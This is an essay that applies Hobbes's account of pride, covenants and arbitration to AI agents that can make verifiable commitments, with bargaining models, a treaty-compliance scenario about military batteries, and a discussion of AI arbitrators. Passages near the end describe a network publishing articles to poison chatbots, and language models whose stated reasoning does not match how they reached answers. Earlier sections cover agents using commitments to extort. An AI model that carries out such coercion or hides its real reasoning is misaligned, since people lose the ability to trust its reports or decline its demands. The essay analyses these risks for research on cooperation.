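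Hobbes thinks pride leads to violence because each man wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself. When he sees a sign of contempt, he tries to harm the person who showed it, so that this person and others who see the example will value him more. The slight may be aimed at his family, nation or profession. Hobbes also thinks that nearly all people consider themselves wiser than others, because they see their own wisdom close up and other people's from a distance. Two people who each think themselves wiser than the other cannot both get the respect they expect.

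Agents could bind themselves to be polite. Hobbes's eighth law of nature forbids any sign of hatred or contempt, because most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. But a speaker's covenant to be polite doesn't stop the listener from taking offence. Hobbes says that vainglorious men are prone to mistake the ordinary freedom of conversation for contempt. Even generosity can offend. Hobbes says that a man who receives more from an equal than he can hope to repay comes to hate him in secret, because the debt feels like servitude.

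### How much of the war comes from pride

In his 1936 book on Hobbes, Leo Strauss gave pride the central place. He thought Hobbes's politics rested on a moral contrast between vanity, which is unjust, and the fear of violent death, which is just. On this reading, the state exists mainly to restrain vanity. Strauss recognised that Hobbes later wrote less about vanity and more about a morally neutral striving for power, and he attributed the change to the influence of natural science. *Leviathan* still contains good evidence for Strauss's view. At the end of chapter 28, Hobbes says he took the name from the Book of Job, where God calls Leviathan "king of all the children of pride".

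Gabriella Slomp also sees a change between the early works and *Leviathan*. According to her *From genus to species*, glory is the ultimate motive of most people, if not all, in *The Elements of Law* (1640), but motivates only some in *Leviathan*. She doesn't think this makes glory less important. In a later chapter, *Hobbes on Glory and Civil Strife* (2007), she argues that glory-seekers are the original source of conflict and the reason only an absolute power can keep the peace. Baliga and Sjöström's model makes this plausible, since in it a few aggressive leaders can frighten all the others into attacking.

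Arash Abizadeh disagrees about which kind of pride matters. *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* (2020) argues that Hobbes at first traced war mainly to vainglorious people who want to dominate others, but dropped that argument in *Leviathan*. Hobbes kept a version of another argument, in which touchy people compare themselves with others and take disagreement as contempt. People who enjoy conquest still appear in chapter 13, but only in a supporting role. Enforcing contracts would neither neutralise glory nor magnify the fear of death, which are the tasks Abizadeh had already given the sovereign in *Hobbes on the Causes of War* (2011).

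Slomp and Abizadeh also differ over whether glory is comparative. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes defines it as a sense of one's own power above that of a rival, but the definition in *Leviathan* mentions no rival. Slomp thinks Hobbes still means the joy of superiority, while Abizadeh thinks he moved away from the comparative conception. The difference matters because two people who can both enjoy being powerful cannot each be superior to the other. The passage on bees and ants favours Slomp, since Hobbes says there that man's joy consists in comparing himself with others.

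### Dividing ten units

To see how comparative glory affects a negotiation, suppose two agents must divide 10 units or fight over them. War destroys 4 units, the winner takes the remaining 6, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each agent's payoff is its own share plus *g* times its lead over the other. An agent with *g* = 0 cares only about its own share, while one with *g* = 1 gives equal weight to its share and its lead.

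An agent that receives *x* leaves 10 − *x* for the other, so its lead is 2*x* − 10 and the deal is worth *x* + *g*(2*x* − 10). War is worth 3 on average whatever *g* is, because the glory of a victory and the humiliation of a defeat cancel out at even odds. The agent therefore accepts a share if

*x* ≥ (3 + 10*g*)/(1 + 2*g*).

With *g* = 0, each agent accepts 3 or more, so both accept any share from 3 to 7. With *g* = 1, both accept only a share from 4.33 to 5.67.

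| Weight on one's lead (*g*) | Shares that suit both at even odds | Confidence of victory above which no deal exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4 to 6 | 67% |
| 1 | 4.33 to 5.67 | 61% |
| 2 | 4.6 to 5.4 | 57% |
| 5 | 4.82 to 5.18 | 53% |

The more agents care about their lead, the closer the division has to be to equal. This fits Hobbes's ninth law of nature, which requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals, whether or not they are, because men who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Glory of this kind makes agents hard to bargain with, but it gives them no reason to fight, because an equal split suits both at any value of *g*.

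Adding vainglory changes the result. Suppose that *g* is 1 and each agent thinks it would win with probability 0.7. Victory is worth 12 (6 units and a lead of 6) and defeat is worth −6, so each values war at 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.6. A share of *x* is worth 3*x* − 10, so each agent demands at least 5.53. The two demands add up to about 11, but there are only 10 units to divide, so no deal exists. If the agents were equally overconfident but did not care about their lead, each would accept 4.2 and they could still make peace. The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence it takes to rule out every deal when both agents are equally overconfident.

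A commitment device cannot help here because it binds parties only to terms they have accepted, and these two have accepted none. James Fearon likewise distinguishes wars caused by private information about strength from wars caused by an inability to commit.

Glory causes much less trouble when both sides gain equally, as they do in the first performer's covenant if both perform. A contract that makes a cheat compensate its partner works if the payment is more than 1 when *g* is 0, or more than 1.33 when *g* is 1. A payment of 1.5 is enough however large *g* is.

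The example assumes that agents care about fighting only for what it wins them, but Hobbes also describes people who take pleasure in conquest. Suppose victory gives each side more than 4 units of pleasure, on top of anything it captures, and defeat brings no extra loss. Even with accurate beliefs and *g* = 0, each side then values war at more than 5, so no division can satisfy both. If only one side enjoys conquest and gets an extra 6 units from victory, it demands at least 6 and the other will concede up to 7. The other side can therefore concede enough to avoid war, but the peace may not last. Hobbes warns in chapter 28 that a sovereign who gives benefits to a powerful subject out of fear encourages him to extort more.

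### Correcting false estimates

If vainglory causes war by making agents overestimate their chances, agents might avoid war by proving how strong they are. Hobbes's people cannot do this. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he says that before there is a government, only battle reveals who is stronger. AI agents might instead prove their strength by letting a program inspect their resources. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study this possibility in "Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" (2022), where agents can commit to disclose private information on conditions, for instance only to an agent that is bound not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain assumptions, agents with this ability can reach efficient outcomes.

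If disclosure brings both estimates in the example down to 0.5, A can again receive anything from 4.33 to 5.67. Agreement on any other odds also leaves room for a deal. Suppose both sides learn from inspection that A would win with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. With *g* = 1, A still demands at least 5.53, but B now accepts as little as 3.13, so A can receive anything from 5.53 to 6.87.

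B then has to accept less than half because of public proof that it is weaker, which may itself be humiliating. Peace gives B at most 4.47 units, which is worth 4 points more to it than war. B would fight only if it counted the humiliation as worse than losing 4 points. A calculating agent has no reason to weigh humiliation so heavily, but Hobbes thought most men would risk their lives for revenge, so he would expect some people to.

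Vain agents may also refuse inspection. Hobbes's boasters avoid danger because they expect it to expose them, and an inspection would expose them too. This weakens the argument that only dangerous agents have a reason to refuse. A neighbour who assumes that anyone who refuses is hiding weapons may attack a boaster who has none. Inspectors can also count resources more easily than they can predict the outcome of a war, so two proud agents may look at the same figures and each conclude that it would win.

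### How commitment arms the ambitious

In the cases so far, commitment has been at worst useless, but it can also make conflict more likely, because an agent can bind itself to a demand as easily as to a peace agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this to the seller. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

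In the division example, suppose *g* is 0 and both sides know the odds are even. A binds itself to fight unless it gets 6.9 units. B can have 3.1 by giving in or an average of 3 by fighting, so it gives in. But B can make the same commitment. If both do so before either sees what the other has done, their demands are incompatible and they fight. If neither commits, they split the 10 units equally.

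This is a version of the game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each commits 95% of the time, war breaks out about 90% of the time, and each gets an average of 3.2. If the only demand they could commit to were a more modest 6, each would commit half the time, and they would fight in a quarter of cases. These agents fight because they can bind themselves, even though they are not proud or overconfident and never break their word.

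If each side could immediately see the other's commitment, whoever committed first would force the other to give way. Agents therefore have a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought about what to demand or what is fair. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the problem of commitment races in 2019. The commitment folk theorem does not rule this out, since it allows very unequal divisions to be stable.

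*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to commit "dual-use" for reasons like these. One of its examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays. Victims would pay more readily if the hacker could bind himself to restore the files. The paper also suggests that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if their owners could credibly threaten to use them unless complicated demands were met.

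Extortion shows most clearly what a commitment adds. Suppose the attacker would lose 1 by attacking, the victim would lose 10, and the attacker demands 6 to call it off. If the attacker has made no commitment, a victim who expects him to act in his own interest can refuse, because attacking after a refusal would only lose the attacker 1. If the attacker has bound himself to attack after a refusal, the victim does better to pay 6 than lose 10. A victim who has visibly bound himself never to pay is safe from an attacker who has not yet committed. But if the attacker committed first, the attack goes ahead, and the victim loses 10 and the attacker 1.

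A commitment that nobody can undo is also dangerous when it rests on a mistake. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Once triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it. They compare it with an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues point out that some threats are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines.

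### Promises made under threat

Hobbes says that promises made under threat are binding in the state of nature, so a prisoner who promises a ransom owes it. More generally, he thinks that whatever a man may lawfully do without an obligation, he may lawfully covenant to do out of fear. In chapter 20 he explains why he cannot give up this rule. Every sovereign's power rests on fear, so if fear made covenants void, no subject would be obliged to obey.

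The rule is of limited use to a robber among human beings, because a victim who gets away can refuse to pay. Verifiable commitment removes that limit. A robber could make a traveller who carries no money bind himself on the spot to hand over next year's income. This might save the life of a traveller who had nothing else to offer, but it also gives robbers a reason to target people who carry no money.

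Once there is a government, Hobbes allows a remedy for promises made under threat. A man who has promised money to a thief must pay only "till the Civill Law discharge" him, and in chapter 20 Hobbes says that a sovereign can release people from such promises. The sovereign therefore cancels some covenants and enforces others, but no later judgment can cancel a commitment that is impossible to undo. Agents could include a clause voiding any commitment that was extorted, but a robber who could read the clause would refuse to accept the promise, and somebody would still have to decide what counted as extortion.

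Agents can protect themselves better by acting beforehand. A shop whose safe opens only in the morning gives a robber nothing to demand at night, as long as he knows about the lock. Similarly, an agent could make itself unable to take on large commitments without a delay of several days. But the delay would also prevent it from making an urgent peace agreement.

Hobbes's rule that an earlier covenant voids a later one also favours whoever moves first. If a man gives a right to one person today and promises it to another tomorrow, the second promise is void because he no longer has the right. An ambitious agent could exploit this by first transferring to an ally its right to concede more than 3.1 units, so that any later promise to give its rival 5 would be void. Earlier covenants could also obstruct the founding of a commonwealth. In chapter 18, Hobbes assumes that people who institute a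 sovereign have no earlier covenant that conflicts with doing so, but agents that had been racing to commit might well have one.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting the kinds of commitment that AI systems may make and keeping humans involved where the stakes are highest, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. They also recommend research on systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. These measures make mistakes less deadly, but they also weaken the commitments that keep the peace, because a human who can stop an agent from carrying out a threat can usually also stop it from keeping a promise. Somebody also has to impose the restrictions on agents that would not accept them voluntarily.

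They also favour institutions such as reputation systems, which are harder to use for threats. To become known for carrying out threats, an agent has to carry some out, accept the loss each time and escape punishment afterwards. A commitment device lets it make credible threats without doing any of this. But reputation was the least effective of the four kinds of device in the CoopEval experiments by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, so relying on it could mean much less cooperation.

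Leskelä mentions the older idea that transparent agents could form an alliance by merging their goals. In the division example, merging would remove glory. If two agents with the same *g* add their goals together with equal weight, the terms for their leads cancel, because one agent's lead is the other's deficit. The combined goal is then the total number of units, which is 10 in peace and 6 in war. But the agents must first agree to merge and decide how to divide the units, and each will refuse a division that it thinks is worse than war. Two vainglorious agents that each demand 5.53 of the 10 units could not agree on a division, so they would not merge.

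Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest remedy in "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing" (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. They call it safe if the owners of two agents can be sure of it without predicting how the agents will play.

For example, the owners of the two agents in the division example could agree to replace war with a simulated war that has the same odds and destroys nothing. They would instruct their agents to bargain as if the simulation were a real war that left the winner 6 units. If the agents would have made a deal, they still make the same one. If they would have fought, they run the simulation instead and the winner takes all 10 units, so each owner averages 5 units rather than 3.

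Threats remain as profitable as before, but carrying them out no longer destroys anything. One side alone can adopt a surrogate goal, a related idea from Tobias Baumann. An agent with such a goal cares as much about preventing something harmless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere of a particular size, as it does about what it really values. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody suffers if he does.

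These proposals depend on agents taking the substitute exactly as seriously as the real thing. An agent that knew a simulated war was harmless might make greater demands, and the improvement would no longer be safe. The other side must also be able to verify that the agent was built to take the substitute this seriously.

Pride can also make an owner reject the simulation. Suppose an owner with *g* = 1 is 70% sure of winning a real war but expects only an even chance in the simulation. He values the war at 6.6 and the simulation at 5, so he prefers to fight. An equally overconfident owner who did not care about his lead would value war at 4.2 and accept the simulation. Someone who enjoys conquest may want a real war regardless.

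The owners may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied this problem in 2024 using programs that can renegotiate before a conflict. They proved that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any outcome that wastes nothing. They also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more. In the game where each agent can commit to demand 6.9, the guaranteed payoff is 3.1, barely more than the 3 it would get from war.

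### Whether machines have glory

Hobbes defines glory as a kind of joy, and nobody knows whether a machine can feel joy. But the division example applies to any agent that gives up part of its own share to stay ahead, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can test for that behavior.

Hammond and colleagues list competition and human data among the possible sources of undesirable dispositions in AI systems. Either could produce something like glory. Training that rewards an agent for beating others teaches it to value its lead, and human data includes accounts of quarrels, which often describe the motives Hobbes had in mind. The simplest source is an owner's instruction to finish ahead of a rival. The models in CoopEval were told to maximise their own points, so their success with contracts is poor evidence about agents given that instruction. A better test would tell agents to finish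 ahead of a rival and have them negotiate unequal divisions. Researchers could then raise each side's estimate of its chances and see whether deals disappear as the table predicts.

Even an agent without pride may have practical reasons to act proudly. In chapter 27, Hobbes describes a man who avenges a small insult because he fears that others will otherwise treat him the same way. A machine could reason like this without taking offence. Hobbes also attributes the "restless desire of power after power" partly to insecurity, since a man cannot be sure of keeping what he has without acquiring more. Verifiable commitments should weaken both motives, because an agent has less need of a fearsome reputation when others have bound themselves not to attack it. They would not weaken a love of superiority for its own sake.

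When an agent acts for someone else, its owner may be proud even if the agent is not. An owner might take an insult to his agent as personally as one to his family. He may reject a good deal because a rival got a better one. But an agent can also keep the two owners apart. It can leave out a sarcastic remark when it reports an offer, and it has no face, so the other side can't take offense at its smile.

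Owners who are not proud may still want proud agents. Suppose two owners care only about their own shares, the odds are even, and the agents always agree on the midpoint of the range of splits both accept. If both agents have *g* = 0, each owner gets 5. If one owner sends an agent with *g* = 1, that agent refuses anything below 4.33, while the other accepts as little as 3. The new midpoint gives the proud agent's owner 5.67 and the other owner 4.33. The second owner can get back to 5 by sending a proud agent too.

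Each owner therefore does better with a proud agent whatever the other does. When both have one, they get the same 5 units as before, but peace is more fragile because no deal is possible once both sides are more than 61% sure of winning, instead of 83%. Schelling noticed a human version of this when he wrote that extortionists employ thugs and sadists to make their threats believable. A conditional commitment would help here, since each owner could agree to send a modest agent if the other verifiably did the same.

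Pride can also support promises. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that only two things in human nature can strengthen a man's word: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and "a Glory, or Pride in appearing not to need to breake it". In chapter 15 he describes the just man as having a gallantry that makes him scorn to owe his comfort to fraud. He thinks this kind of pride is too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. A verifiable commitment makes a promise reliable without such pride wherever the terms are clear. But pride still matters when a contract has left something out, because a partner who would be ashamed to exploit the gap is less likely to do so.

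## Whether binding promises settle disputes about what was agreed

People who fully intend to keep their word can still disagree about what they promised. In his sixteenth law of nature, in *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes writes that even if "men be never so willing to observe these Lawes", they can still dispute whether someone did something, which is a question of fact, and whether it was against the law, which is a question of right. Unless the parties covenant to accept the judgment of a third person, whom Hobbes calls an arbitrator, they are "as farre from Peace as ever".

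Nobody in this passage has cheated or wants to. If Hobbes is right, people need a judge even when no one has to enforce their covenants, and agents that could not break a covenant would need a judge too.

### Why the parties cannot judge for themselves

In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares reasoning to adding up an account. Arithmetic is infallible, but even the best accountants make mistakes, and a total isn't correct just because many people have approved it. Two parties who dispute an account must therefore agree to treat an arbitrator's reason as right reason. Otherwise they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided, because there is no natural standard they can both consult. People who demand that right reason should decide usually mean their own reason. Hobbes finds them as intolerable as a card player who treats whichever suit he holds most of as trumps.

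Many disputes, unlike the total of an account, have no correct answer that a computer could find. In chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes describes good and evil as names for what people desire and dislike, which differs between people and even in the same person at different times. Two agents with different goals could both reason perfectly and still disagree.

The seventeenth law also forbids anyone to judge his own cause. Hobbes's first reason is that people favour themselves. His second is that even if one party could be perfectly fair, the other has an equal claim to be the judge, and having two judges would leave the dispute unsettled.

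Writing the terms down does not remove the problem. According to chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, every law needs interpretation. People misread short laws because a word or two has several meanings, and long laws are more obscure because they contain many such words. A commentary only adds more words to argue over. The legislator's purpose settles the meaning, and a sovereign can always explain his purpose or change the law. But a covenant between equals has two authors, who may have intended different things, so looking for the intention behind the words may not settle what was agreed.

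### Disagreement and conviction

In Abizadeh's disagreement theory, Hobbesian war comes mainly from people taking disagreement as contempt, and less from scarcity, selfishness or the struggle to survive. The remedy is therefore mostly a matter of ideas, and the sovereign's main function is to settle the meaning of the most controversial words in social life, reduce public disagreement and root out subversive doctrines.

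Disagreement can thus lead to war in two ways. In chapters 5 and 15, people fight because they have no other way to reach a decision. In Abizadeh's theory, they fight because they take the disagreement itself as an insult. Agents without pride would not be insulted but would still have no way to reach a decision. An arbitrator could give them one, but would do less than Abizadeh's sovereign. Hobbes says in chapter 26 that a judge's sentence is law only for the parties in that case, so everyone else could go on using the disputed word as they liked.

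Sharon Lloyd arrives at the sovereign as judge by a different argument. In *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan* (1992), she argues that Hobbes never thought force alone could keep order, because people have "transcendent interests" that override the fear of death. Her examples in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, an interview with Marshall, are martyrs, revolutionaries and parents who protect their children. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War partly on ambitious preachers who taught ordinary people that rebellion was their religious duty. No punishment can deter someone who believes he will lose eternal life by obeying. Soldiers can hold such beliefs too, which is why Hobbes, writing about people who do not know their duty, asked: "An army you will say. But what shall force the army?"

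On Lloyd's reading, a sovereign is essentially a designated adjudicator. People do not have to agree about religion or morality as long as they agree to defer to him. They may have different reasons for deferring, such as wanting to be saved or wanting to raise their children in safety. They also share a reason, because each person wants others to submit their quarrels with her to a judge, and by the golden rule she must do the same.

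If Lloyd is right, verifiable commitment has an advantage over the sword because it doesn't depend on fear. A believer who has bound himself stays bound even if a new preacher persuades him that he should never have agreed. But he will refuse to bind himself to anything he already thinks sinful, and he will interpret the terms he has accepted according to his beliefs.

### The battery agreement

Suppose delegates A and B, representing two neighbouring countries that have come close to war, make verifiable commitments. A will keep its drones away from the border while B holds fewer than 100 units of military batteries, and B will stay below 100 while the drones stay away. A month later, inspectors find 140 units in B's warehouses, 60 of which B has labelled as a hospital reserve.

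Whether the 60 units are really set aside for hospitals is a question of fact. The text allows several answers to the question of right, which is whether a hospital reserve counts as military. For the last row of the table, suppose B stores half the hospital reserve near its army bases.

| A battery is military if | Units | Has B kept its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| The army holds it | 80 | Yes |
| It fits military equipment | 140 | No |
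| It could reach an army unit within a day | 110 | No |

Better sensors would help with only one of these readings, the count of 110. If a count may be wrong by 10% either way, 110 could show up as anything from 99 to 121, which could be under or over the limit. A count of 80 would always show up as under the limit (72 to 88), and a count of 140 as over it (126 to 154). Even if A and B agree on every number in the table, they can still disagree about whether B has broken its promise.

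A programmer could write any of the three definitions into the delegates' code, and the code would apply it without error. But this would show only which definition the programmer chose, not which one the parties agreed on. If A's program counts 140 units and B's counts 80, A's program sends the drones back, and B's treats their return as a breach and lifts the limit on batteries. Each delegate has kept its promise as its program defines it, yet the agreement collapses before anyone in either government has contacted the other side.

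The parties could avoid this by running a single shared program and agreeing that whatever it does is what they agreed. This works well for a simple payment, but someone still has to tell the program which batteries are military. If B or A's inspectors provide the labels, one party is the judge in its own cause. If a third party provides them, A and B have appointed an arbitrator, whatever they call it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi's contract system does this openly when it appoints an expert procedure to rate a hotel.

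Hobbes makes a related distinction in chapter 26. Public registers and seals prove that a text is the law, but the law's authority comes from the sovereign, so the law is "verified, I say, not authorized" by them. Like a seal, attested hardware can prove that both delegates are running the agreed text, but it does not settle what "military" means.

### Better drafting

A and B could have defined their terms more carefully. If the limit had covered every battery that fits military equipment, B's hospitals would have used 60 units and left fewer than 40 for the army. B would probably have asked for a limit of 160, and A might have refused. They may both have been able to sign only because the word was vague. With a precise definition, they would still have had the dispute, but it would have been better to have it then, before either side had given anything up.

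A mediator could help at this stage. *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational*, which its author wrote with Claude Opus 4.5, makes an untested proposal to run a language model inside sealed hardware that all parties have checked. Each party sends the model its true position, encrypted. The model outputs either the minimum conditions for a deal or a statement that no deal is possible, and after a failure it deletes everything. Because it processes both positions in plain language, it could detect that A and B meant different things by "military battery" before either signed.

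The proposal leaves several problems open. Parties may submit false positions, and B has a reason to keep quiet about its definition if the misunderstanding lets it store another 60 units. The model may be biased. Somebody also has to make sure the parties comply afterwards, and for this the proposal suggests confidential progress reports with proofs that the reports are valid. Such a proof could show that 60 batteries are in a hospital's storeroom, but not that batteries stored there count as civilian.

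Hobbes separates mediators from arbitrators. His fifteenth law requires safe conduct for people who mediate peace, while his sixteenth gives the decision in a dispute to an arbitrator. This design fills the mediator's role, as do the mediators in the CoopEval experiments, which carried out a published plan and had no disputed words to interpret.

AI agents can search very long documents quickly, so they could work with much longer agreements. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how states could bind their AI agents to treaties, suggests that these agreements could set separate obligations for individual military bases, close loopholes in advance and include rules for technologies that may appear later. It acknowledges that longer texts can introduce new ambiguities, as Hobbes thought, and that states sometimes agree only on superficial ideas.

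Even a very long text will miss something. Suppose B switches to a battery that stores three times as much energy. It could then stay within the limit by holding 90 units that store as much energy as 270 of the old ones. A could keep its drones at home and send armed ground robots to the border. Each would be complying with the text of an agreement that no longer protects the other.

### Agents that interpret the treaty themselves

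*Treaty-Following AI* does not try to turn a treaty into exact code. Its agents would carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would break a designated treaty, and they would read the treaty in ordinary language. Before acting, an agent would:

1. look for anything in its goal or plan that might break the treaty;
2. find the relevant provision and work through the plausible readings of it;
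3. consult other rules of international law, or the rulings of a tribunal, if the text is unclear;
4. estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuse if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

For the second step, the article relies mainly on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which interpreters must read the words in good faith, with their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If only one of two readings would let the treaty achieve its purpose, they should choose that one. This rules out the more absurd loopholes, such as B sticking hospital labels on all 140 units, since the treaty would then restrict nothing. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because a limit on the army's own stock and a limit on all usable batteries would both make an attack harder.

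According to the article, a neutral judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible reading that suits the government. The article predicts that states will want agents that behave at least partly like the lawyer, and suggests that small differences in interpretation may be acceptable.

In the battery case the difference would be large. Suppose the treaty lets an agent act if the risk of a breach is below 20%. B's agent thinks there is a 15% chance that the hospital reserve counts as military, so it keeps the batteries. A's agent thinks the chance is 85%, which leaves only a 15% risk that sending the drones back would be a breach, so it sends them. Both agents have stayed within the risk the treaty permits, and the countries are again close to war.

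Dividing the work among several agents creates another gap. One of B's agents buys batteries for the hospitals, a second declares some of them surplus, and a third transfers surplus stock to the army. Each step may look legal by itself. The article warns that every agent in such a group may conclude that the others are responsible for any illegality.

The article's answer to many of these problems is a tribunal with the final say on what the treaty means. It could decide both real and hypothetical disputes, giving agents a growing body of rulings to consult. This would make the readings of A's and B's agents converge and tie those readings to human judgment.

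### Binding oneself to a sentence

Someone who hopes to do without a sovereign has a good reply to Hobbes. His sixteenth law of nature, which applies even to people who have no government, requires them to submit their disputes to an arbitrator, but it doesn't require that the arbitrator have the power to enforce his decisions. Hobbes's arbitrator needs that power because the promise to accept his decision is itself a covenant, and the loser may break it. Agents could remove this weakness by binding themselves in advance to do whatever the arbitrator decides, and he would then need only the power to announce his decision.

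Suppose that the winner of a dispute gains 10 and the loser loses 10, while each side loses 4 if the dispute is never settled. Before they know who will win, both sides prefer arbitration at even odds, which is worth 0 on average, to losing 4. After the ruling, the loser would rather ignore it and lose 4 than obey it and lose 10, and so would break an ordinary promise to obey. If both sides can foresee this, an arbitrator who cannot enforce a ruling is useless to them unless they can bind themselves to obey it.

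Now let the amount at stake vary. If the loser loses *L* and an unsettled dispute costs each side *c*, a party that expects to win with probability *p* should agree to arbitration when 10*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is at least −*c*, or in other words when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *c*)/(*L* + 10).

| Cost of losing (*L*) | Cost of an unsettled dispute (*c*) | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 30% |
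| 100 | 4 | 87% |
| 100 | 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 90 | 9% |

Two equal parties can agree on a fair arbitrator only if this figure is 50% or less. They will accept a judge who might rule disastrously against them if they expect an unsettled dispute to be nearly as bad, so high stakes alone don't prevent agreement. Arbitration fails in the second row, where losing would be a disaster but doing nothing would only be annoying.

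### Choosing an impartial arbitrator

Hobbes's eighteenth law excludes any arbitrator who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory than from the other's. Hobbes says such a person has taken an unavoidable bribe, and nobody can be obliged to trust him. Under the eleventh law, he argues that a partial judge discourages people from using judges at all, and so becomes a cause of war.

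The parties may nevertheless choose a biased arbitrator. Suppose losing would leave each side 100 worse off, but an unsettled dispute would leave the stronger side 4 worse off and the weaker side 90 worse off. The stronger side will accept arbitration only if it has at least an 87% chance of winning, and the weaker side only if it has at least a 9% chance. They can agree on an arbitrator who favours the stronger side nine times out of ten, but not on a fair one. *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational* notes a similar problem with human arbitration, which powerful parties often resist because uncertainty lets them exploit their strength. Verifiable commitment does nothing to correct this bias, and it would hold the weaker side to every biased ruling.

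An AI arbitrator would have some of the qualities Hobbes wants in a judge. In chapter 26 he says that a good judge need not be a lawyer, but should understand equity, despise unnecessary wealth, be able to set aside fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion, and listen patiently and remember what he has heard. A machine can be patient, and it has no use for wealth. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a simulated war crimes appeal in which the older model GPT-4o followed precedent closely and was not swayed by sympathetic portraits of the defendant. Hobbes would have approved of its resistance to sympathy but not of its close adherence to precedent, since he thought a judge should not repeat an earlier judge's mistake.

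The eighteenth law is harder for a machine to satisfy. A developer may do business with one of the parties and can influence a model through training or hidden instructions. According to the article, a model built by a government might arouse even more suspicion. The parties also cannot rely on the reasons a model gives. In experiments reported in the article, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their own answers.

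One safeguard is to run several models and require them to agree. If three independent models each have a 70% chance of choosing B's reading, they will be unanimous in only 37% of cases, leaving 63% unsettled. A majority vote would always produce a decision. By Hobbes's argument about accounts, majority support would not make the decision correct. However, an arbitrator's decision ends a dispute because the parties have agreed to accept it, and a vote can end one just as well if they have agreed to accept that.

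A party could also corrupt the material that an AI judge reads. The article describes a pro-Russian network of websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In tests from 2025, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least 33% of the time. B could likewise spend years publishing documents that describe its batteries as medical equipment. The remedy is to let the judge read only authenticated records, but the parties then have to agree on which records those are.

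The parties should also choose a judge who does not operate the sensors. Under Hobbes's nineteenth law of nature, when the parties contradict each other about the facts, the judge must rely on a third witness, or on a third and a fourth. In chapter 26 of Leviathan, a judge who happens to have seen the crime himself must ask for another judge and testify as a witness. An arbitrator who ran the cameras in B's warehouses would be judging evidence he had produced himself.

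AI arbitrators have a great advantage over human ones because the parties can test them beforehand on thousands of imaginary disputes. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could keep testing their agents until everyone accepted the results. But if the tests predict the arbitrator's decisions well, choosing the arbitrator amounts to choosing the decisions. B already knows that it keeps a hospital reserve, so it will insist on a model that treats such reserves as civilian. Testing works best for disputes in which neither side can predict which position it will defend.

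### Jurisdiction and new cases

Suppose A and B choose an arbitrator and bind themselves to accept its rulings in any dispute about military batteries. B can still argue that the 60 units raise a question about hospitals, which the arbitrator has no power to decide. If B's program decides whether a dispute falls within the arbitrator's powers, B can escape any ruling by classifying the dispute differently. If the arbitrator decides, it can extend its own powers. The parties could let a second arbitrator settle such questions, but its powers would need limits too. Hobbes uses this regress to argue that the final judge must have unlimited power.

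The World Trade Organization shows how an arbitrator's powers can grow. Its founding treaty formally gave a body of member states' representatives a role in interpreting the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the organisation's panels and its Appellate Body nevertheless came to do much of the interpreting, and that states later contested the Appellate Body's role. The United States blocked the appointment of new members, and from December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear an appeal.

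A commitment to obey every ruling would not have prevented this, because there were no more rulings to obey. Agents that bind themselves to an arbitrator therefore also have to commit to keeping it running and to following a fixed procedure for replacing it if it fails. Each side could strike names from a list, for example, and they could then draw lots among the names that remain. In his thirteenth law, Hobbes already recommends lots for things that people can neither divide nor share.

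Disputes about what was agreed are hardest to settle in new cases. In chapter 26 of Leviathan, Hobbes gives the example of a law that restores a house to anyone thrown out of it by force. A man carelessly leaves his house empty and returns to find intruders who keep him out by force. The words of the law do not cover him, since nobody threw him out, but Hobbes thinks the law obviously does, because the legislator cannot have meant to leave him without a remedy. If a case is too difficult to settle this way, Hobbes says the judge should wait for more authority from the sovereign.

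An arbitrator between equals has no sovereign to ask. When B brings in its new batteries, the arbitrator can ask the parties, but they disagree. If it refuses to rule, the dispute stays open. It can also decide that 90 of the new units count as 270, which is sensible but adds a term nobody agreed to. Hobbes warns that this is how "the interpreter becomes the legislator".

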